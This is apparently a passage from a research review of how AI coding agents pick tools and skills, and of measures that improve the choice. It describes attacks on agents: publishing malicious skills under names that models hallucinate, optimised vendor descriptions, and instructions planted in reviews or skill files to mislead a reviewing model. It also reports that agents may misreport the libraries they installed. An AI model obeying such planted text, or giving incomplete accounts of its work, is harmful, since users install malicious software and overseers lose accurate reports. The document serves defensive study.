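A model that relies on memory can also recommend software that nobody has published. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Skills That Don't Exist*, measured this in July 2026 with 15,000 prompts. They took 5,000 from developer forums and based the other 10,000 on the descriptions of popular real skills. They tested 12 configurations, four with models on their own and eight with agents. All but one could search the web, and the prompts told the models to leave the answer blank if they were unsure.

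Yuan and colleagues counted a name as invented only if they couldn't find a skill with that name in the registries or on GitHub. For seven of the configurations, the table gives the share of distinct recommended names that were invented.

| Configuration | Invented names | Prompts with no recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.5% | 52.5% |
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4-mini | 25.5% | 56.1% |
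| Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex | 29.2% | 76.2% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 34.6% | 90.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no web search | 36.7% | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.4% | 26.6% |
| OpenCode with Ministral-3 8B | 62.0% | 81.8% |

These percentages are the share of different recommended skills that didn't exist, not the chance that a given request produces an invented name. Claude Code, for example, recommended only 234 different skills across all the prompts, and 81 of them didn't exist. The average rate was 43.1% on the forum questions, many of which had no matching skill, and 29.4% on the prompts based on real skills.

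The published counts are also inconsistent. The invented names for the 12 configurations add up to 18,338, but Yuan and colleagues report only 5,669 distinct invented names, 92.8% of which appeared in just one configuration each. Even if the rest appeared in all 12, the sum would be only about 10,200. The smaller total may come from a stricter check, in which case some of the rates in the table are too high.

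Web search didn't solve the problem of invented skill names. Searching for `file-system-operations` returns many pages about file systems, which makes the name look real, but none of them shows that a skill with that name exists. Only a registry lookup can show that. When Yuan and colleagues gave four open models the ten real skill names closest to each request, the average share of invented names fell from 40.8% to 3.2%. The models still named the right skill for at most 16% of the requests that had one.

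Attackers can exploit invented names by asking popular agents for recommendations, noting the invented names that recur and publishing malicious skills under them. Some of the names are predictable enough for this. Over ten runs of the same prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated its most common invented name 7.8 times on average. Across seven configurations and 500 prompts, the 500 most frequent invented names accounted for 57% of all invented recommendations. An attacker would probably do worse in practice, because Yuan and colleagues measured this share on the same prompts that had produced the names.

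They also tried the attack with a harmless skill. Claude Code kept recommending `classification-model-builder`, which didn't exist, so they published an empty placeholder under that name on GitHub. Claude Code then recommended the name again. When they told it to install the skill, it searched GitHub and installed their placeholder. The test shows that the attack can work, but not how often real users would tell Claude Code to install the skill.

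Attackers have already done something similar with packages. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), the company Aikido Security found skills whose instructions ran npm packages that didn't exist, and attackers later registered those names. An agent can choose a real skill and still run an attacker's code because another model invented a package name. Yuan and colleagues cite earlier research in which models invented 5.2% to 21.7% of the packages they recommended. They think the rates are higher for skills because skills are new, since most of the models they tested finished training before the standard for skills came out in December 2025.

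### What memory and search each get wrong

Memory goes out of date, favours familiar products and sometimes supplies names that don't exist. Search can correct outdated information. In one of Ong's examples, a user with a web project asked for a faster program to run its JavaScript. Claude Code recommended Bun as a drop-in replacement, but added that the project's server would still run on Node.js. Codex advised staying with Node.js for now, citing a Vercel page that listed Bun as a beta version.

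But a search also puts vendors' own text in front of the model. In another example, Codex recommended Statsig and cited ten pages. Statsig, its competitors or Vercel had published all of them, and none was an independent test. Small details on such pages can affect the choice. Pinggy reports that agents regularly chose Postmark over the email service Mailgun after reading the words "1-day retention" in the description of Mailgun's free plan. That may have been a good reason to prefer Postmark, but a vendor could rewrite its page to hide a weakness or exaggerate a strength. In a registry, it could also inflate its download count.

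Vendors can also try to influence a model's memory. In an experiment by Blankenstein and colleagues, repeated mentions of one API in training raised its share of the model's choices. This is slower than editing a web page, because the text has to get into a future model's training data. Attackers can act faster by exploiting names that a model invents, because they only have to register a name the model already produces.

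Claude Code's searches in Armature's study suggest that agents turn to the web when a whole field is unfamiliar. They are much worse at noticing that they lack a particular fact. When Yuan and colleagues asked seven models whether specific skills existed, the models' average accuracy on real and invented names was 51%, about the same as guessing. Models may find it even harder to recognise outdated knowledge, because it was once correct. A model that knows a dozen databases has little reason to search for another, even if the prices and limits of those it knows have changed since its training ended.

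## What has been tested to improve the choice

An agent's choice can go wrong in three ways. The agent can favour one of several equal tools because of how it is described or where it appears in the list, so the other providers lose business (favouritism). It can pick a tool that can't do the job or does it slowly or unreliably (poor fit). Or it can install software that harms the user (malice). None of the measures below deals with all three, and one that removes favouritism can make the fit worse.

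| Measure | Favouritism | Poor fit | Malice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits in separate fields, no sales text | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Sponsored" label | Partly | No | No |
| Warning in the agent's instructions | In one model of five | No | No |
| Shuffled order | Only the position effect | No | No |
| Filter for capable tools, then a random pick | Yes | Partly | No |
| Neutral rewriting of descriptions | Partly | Little | Only by weakening promotion |
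| Ranking by failure rate, delay and price | Partly | Yes | No |
| Approved list | No | Depends on the list | Yes, if someone has vetted it |
| Review of contents before installation | No | Partly | Yes |
| Human approval | No | Depends on what the person sees | Depends on what the person sees |

The last three rows reflect what the measures are meant to do, because the sources on them give no success rates.

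### Changing the listing

Providers write the text of a listing, but the registry decides its format. Wang tested whether the format affects the choice, using pairs of tools like those in the newsletter example, where the tool whose limit is too small is the one praised. The models saw each pair in three formats: ordinary prose; separate fields for capabilities, limits and sales text; and the same fields without the sales text. The table shows how often each model picked the capable tool when the limit was a number.

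| Format | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Prose with praise | 49% | 89% |
| Fields plus sales text | 75% | 87% |
| Fields only | 88% | 100% |

Of the 38 points Nano gained, about 26 came from changing the format with the praise still visible, and about 12 from removing the praise. Mini gained nothing from the new format and 13 points from removing the praise.

The fields seem to help nano mainly by reducing the effect of praise. When Wang showed nano the same prose without praise, it picked the capable tool in 84% of trials, and adding fields raised that by only about 4 points. A registry could therefore get most of the benefit by deleting the sales language and keeping the rest of the prose. But someone would have to decide which phrases count as sales language, and that is more open to dispute than a field for the maximum number of recipients.

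The gains varied by task. With fields alone, nano's correct picks rose from 43% to 100% for web search and from 70% to 95% for email. For file sizes they rose from 28% to 70%, so nano still chose a tool with a 5 MB limit for a 300 MB file in almost a third of trials. Wang suggests stating limits in the units that tasks use, but hasn't tested this. Fields also reduced the effect of list order. With prose descriptions, nano picked the capable tool 71 percentage points more often when it came second than first. With fields alone, the gap was 20 points.

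The main drawback is that the fields need to be verified. A provider whose tool accepts 3 recipients could enter 500, and an agent that relies on the field would have no reason to doubt it. Wang didn't test verification, or any model larger than mini in this part of the study. Wang planned the comparison of fields with prose in advance, but separated the two gains only after seeing the data.

A less drastic option is to keep the sales copy and mark it as advertising. In exploratory trials with three consumer tasks, Wang added a "Sponsored" label to the tool with sales copy. In another condition, Wang used no label but warned the agent in its instructions that some tools were commercial partners. The table shows roughly how often each model picked the promoted tool, calculated from the changes Wang reports.

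| Model | No disclosure | "Sponsored" label | Warning in the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | 95% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 99% | 65% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | 74% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 85% | 58% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 34% | 51% |

The label cut the promoted tool's share by 26 to 34 percentage points in four of the five models, but three of those four still chose it more than half the time. Claude overcorrected, choosing it in only about a third of trials even though the two tools differed only in their descriptions, so it might avoid a sponsored tool that is better. As with the star rating, several of these effects, including Claude's, are statistically uncertain.

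The warning changed only Claude's choices, by 12 points. A likely reason is that a general warning doesn't mark either tool, whereas the label appears beside one of them. But a label works only if the registry knows who has paid. A provider can call its own tool "world-class" without paying anyone, and its listing would then carry no label.

### Changing how the agent picks

Shuffling the list is the easiest measure. The model still chooses by position, but no provider benefits from this in the long run. Blankenstein and colleagues point out that shuffling can't remove a preference for a particular provider.

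Shuffling can also remove useful information, because a registry usually puts the best match first. An agent that tends to take the first result would make worse choices from a shuffled list. It seems more sensible to shuffle only results whose scores are nearly equal.

Blankenstein and colleagues tested a stronger measure, in which a small model, Qwen3-14B, reads the request and the list of tools and returns only those that can handle the request. A program then picks one of these at random, and the agent's main model sees only that tool.

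The filter was tested on 1,000 requests, each with eight candidate tools, of which two to five were suitable. Of the tools it kept, 99.6% were suitable (precision). It kept 88.6% of the suitable tools (recall), which means it dropped about one in nine.

| Suitable tools | Recall | Requests for which the filter returned exactly the right set |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77.2% | 54.3% |
| 3 | 88.5% | 73.5% |
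| 4 | 96.3% | 91.0% |
| 5 | 86.1% | 53.5% |

These omissions matter for fairness. The figures imply that when two tools were suitable, the filter returned only one of them for about 46% of requests, so there was no random choice to make. If the filter drops the same provider every time, it is itself biased, and the averages don't show whether this happens.

Even so, the full procedure made GPT-4.1 mini's choices much more even. The distance from an even split between providers fell from 0.338 to 0.108, which means about 11% of choices would still have to move to another provider to make the split even, down from 34%. The distance for list positions fell from 0.422 to 0.079. One weather API remained underused. Blankenstein and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1 mini may have had trouble calling it even when it was the only tool available.

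That API suggests what an agent can lose by choosing at random. Suppose five weather services return the same forecast, but four take 1 second and the fifth takes 11. All five pass the filter because they can all do the job. Choosing at random gives an average wait of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 11 = 3 seconds, while an agent that knew the response times would wait 1 second. If the agent makes ten calls and chooses at random each time, it has an 89% chance of using the slow service at least once.

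The random step could instead give each service a chance proportional to its speed. The four fast services would still get equal shares, 24.4% of requests each, and the slow one would get 2.2%. The average wait would be 1.22 seconds, and the slow service would keep enough traffic to show whether it had improved. But this method needs measured response times, and a provider's description is a poor source for those.

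Sneh and colleagues had the agent's own model rewrite every tool's description in an objective style and then choose from the rewritten list. The table gives the promoted tool's average share of choices across the six models, where an even split would be 20%.

| How the provider promoted the tool | Original descriptions | Rewritten descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed promotional text | 65% | 27% |
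| Automatic rewriting of name and description | 56% | 39% |
| Automatic rewriting, tuned against this defence | not applicable | 48% |

Rewriting descriptions removed most of the advantage of stock promotional sentences. It worked less well against listings that the agent's own model had optimised, and worse still when that model could refine them against the defence. This is probably in part because the defence changed only the descriptions, so a tool renamed "BestWeather" kept that name. Results also varied widely by model. With rewritten descriptions, the optimised tool's share was 27% with Llama 3.1 and 63% with GPT-OSS 20B.

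Rewriting takes one extra model call per description, though a registry could do it once and store the result. A careless rewrite could also drop a limit or condition that the agent needs to choose the right software.

Sneh and colleagues also examined whether a filter could keep manipulative listings out of the catalogue. They measured perplexity, which is high when a text is hard for a language model to predict. Blocking high-perplexity text can catch attacks made of nearly random characters, but the optimised descriptions were fluent, and their perplexity under GPT-2 was slightly lower on average than that of the originals. The two ranges overlapped almost completely, so no threshold could separate them, and blocking low-perplexity text would mostly remove well-written descriptions.

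The optimised descriptions were also much longer than the originals. Sneh and colleagues found that length and perplexity together separated the two fairly well. A simple classifier might therefore catch many optimised descriptions, but the researchers didn't build one, and providers could respond by writing shorter descriptions.

### Giving the agent better evidence

With all of these measures, the agent still chooses from what providers have written about their own tools. *Clearing MCP Navigation Fog with Economics-Aware Hierarchical Tool Routing*, by Yu, Tang and colleagues, describes an alternative: a router, or program that ranks servers and tools for the agent, that records what happens when the tools run.

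The agent's model first writes a short description of the function it needs. The router then scores each server:

score = similarity − 0.1 × expected time to success

expected time to success = (connection time + call time) / [(1 − crash rate) × success rate]

The division accounts for the time lost to failed attempts. A call that works half the time takes two attempts on average, so its expected time doubles. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with two servers that both take 1.2 seconds per attempt.

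| | Server A | Server B |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the request | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Crash rate | 5% | 20% |
| Success rate (cautious estimate) | 70.9% | 45% |
| Expected time to success | 1.78 seconds | 3.33 seconds |
| Score | 0.572 | 0.517 |

A search by meaning alone would put B first, but the router prefers A because B fails so often.

Next, the router sets a maximum price per call for each of the five best servers and drops any that charge more. It ranks the remaining servers' tools by similarity, speed, success rate and price, and gives the agent the top three. After every call it updates its estimates, giving the latest result a weight of 15%. One failure would lower an estimated success rate of 90% to 76.5%. This lets the router react quickly when a tool breaks, but a few chance failures can also lower a good tool's ranking.

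Yu and colleagues compared the router with a search by similarity alone on 95 tasks, using 81 servers with 810 tools. Both methods gave the agent the same number of candidates.

| | Similarity only | With failure rates, delay and price |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, Qwen-Plus | about 23% | 48.4% |
| Tasks completed, Claude Sonnet 4 | about 26% | 62.1% |
| Spending on tools, Qwen-Plus | $6.88 | $4.41 |
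| Spending on tools, Claude Sonnet 4 | $15.57 | $7.48 |

Success more than doubled with both models, while spending fell by 36% and 52%. Yu and colleagues simulated the spending by assigning each tool a random price from one of two ranges based on public price lists. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, judged whether the agent had completed each task. Better queries may account for part of the gain, because the similarity search used the original request while the router used the agent's description of the function it needed.

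Yu and colleagues also removed parts of the router one at a time. The full router placed 53% of the right tools in its top three. This fell to 38% without the data on success and delay, which is good evidence that the data help. It fell to 42% without the price limit, and to 36% when the router ranked all the tools directly instead of choosing servers first.

Failure rates are harder for providers to manipulate than descriptions because they come from use. But the router's score also includes similarity, which providers can raise through wording. New tools have no record, so they face much the same barrier as skills without downloads. The router also offers little protection against malicious tools, since one that does its advertised job well would earn a good success rate.

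Past records may also be of little help with an unusual request. An agent could instead try several tools on the user's task and compare the results. Yu and colleagues mention an earlier method, GRETEL, that runs candidate tools and reorders them according to the outcome. This is fairly easy for a Nairobi forecast, since the agent can query three services and discard any that return nothing.

Trying several tools before choosing one is much less suitable for sending a newsletter, because each trial might send the email again. Stein estimates that most tool use involves tools that change something outside the model, so this limitation affects a large share of what agents do. Trying five tools also means paying for up to five calls, and a malicious tool can do damage during the trial. A test account or an isolated environment would reduce these risks, but somebody has to set it up.

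Registries could also run a much simpler trial by regularly trying to start each server, as Afsar did once, and displaying the result. This would spare agents many failures.

Agents could also share what they learn. In October 2026 Armature, the company that had compared the choices of Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, launched agent.reviews, where agents review tools. An agent that has just used a calendar tool could report problems missing from listings, such as a confusing parameter or a call that timed out. With enough honest reviews, an agent would not have to discover every fault itself.

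But providers can game reviews too. One provider can run thousands of agents that praise its tool, much as O'Reilly ran a loop to add downloads. A review site would need fraud detection like Vercel's for installs, and accepting reviews only from agents with a recorded call to the tool would help. Attackers can also put instructions in a review for the model that reads it. Armature's customers make developer tools, so they have an interest in good reviews.

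Honest reviewers can also be wrong. An agent using Silverfort's skill would have had no obvious reason to complain if its calendar functions worked. The agents in Yan and colleagues' study still completed their tasks with the similar skills that left out important requirements, so they might have praised those skills too.

### Limiting what the agent may install

A company can also limit the agent to an approved list of packages or skills that people have vetted. This could stop most malicious software if the vetting is good and somebody also checks updates. It doesn't prevent favouritism, since the agent can still prefer one approved tool for no good reason, and the people who write the list may have favourites too.

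How well agents follow such lists is less clear. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (Lulla and Zhang, 2026) describes a controlled test with Claude Code and Codex, but it is a study protocol and contains no results. The agents will build five projects, including a web server and a message broker, in both Python and JavaScript. Each project has five stages, and at each one the agent must either install a library or write the code itself.

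For each of these decisions, the researchers will take the five most downloaded suitable packages. An instruction file will list them as approved in one condition and prohibited in another, and both will be compared with a condition that has no list. The prohibited list looks like the harder test because models already tend to choose popular libraries, and an agent could appear to obey the approved list while choosing what it would have chosen anyway.

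Another part of the protocol compares instructing the model to prefer an existing library with explicitly banning it from writing the function from scratch. Lulla and Zhang expect the ban to work better. Either way, the rule is only text that the model may fail to follow. A package manager or company registry that refuses unapproved software would enforce the rule whatever the model chooses.

Silverfort makes a similar distinction with ClawNet, its security add-on for OpenClaw. The researchers built it as a plugin because the model might skip or ignore a skill that tells it to check other skills. The plugin intercepts every attempt to install a skill, has the agent's model check the contents for malicious patterns, reports the findings to the user, and blocks or allows the installation.

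Reviewing a skill's files before installation is useful because agents otherwise tend to read its full instructions only after installing it. The review can find a hidden upload command that no listing would mention. It might also show that a skill handles only Google Calendar when the user needs Outlook, although ClawNet checks for malicious behavior, not whether a skill meets the user's needs.

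Silverfort gives no figures for how many malicious skills ClawNet catches or how many harmless ones it blocks. In Silverfort's own experiment, nothing flagged the planted skill as malicious, because its hidden code looked like ordinary usage reporting. Many honest programs also send usage data, so a strict reviewer would raise a lot of false alarms. The agent's own model also does the review, and an attacker could write in the files that the code is safe. Running the check with a separate model that cannot install anything would limit the damage, but would require another model call.

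The remaining safeguard is to have a person approve the installation. Approval helps only if the person knows something the agent doesn't, or at least looks at different information. Dai and colleagues' test with human readers showed that descriptions alone aren't enough. The person could also check the publisher's identity, the permissions a tool requests and the files it contains, but this takes time. A person who has to approve every small package will probably start approving them without looking.

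For user input to improve the choice, the agent has to ask for it. Lulla and Zhang plan to run coding agents with and without approval controls and record whether the agents raise the choice of library with the user before installing anything. The study will measure how often agents consult the user, but not whether the user's answer leads to a better library.

Lulla and Zhang will also measure how accurately the agents report which libraries they used. If an agent uses four new libraries and names three of them in its reply, its coverage is 75%. If it also names one it never used, three of its four names are correct, so its precision is also 75%. The researchers expect both figures to be below 100% even when the instructions require a full list. If they are right, a user who relies on the agent's summary will miss some of the software it installed, and would do better to check the project's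 dependency files.
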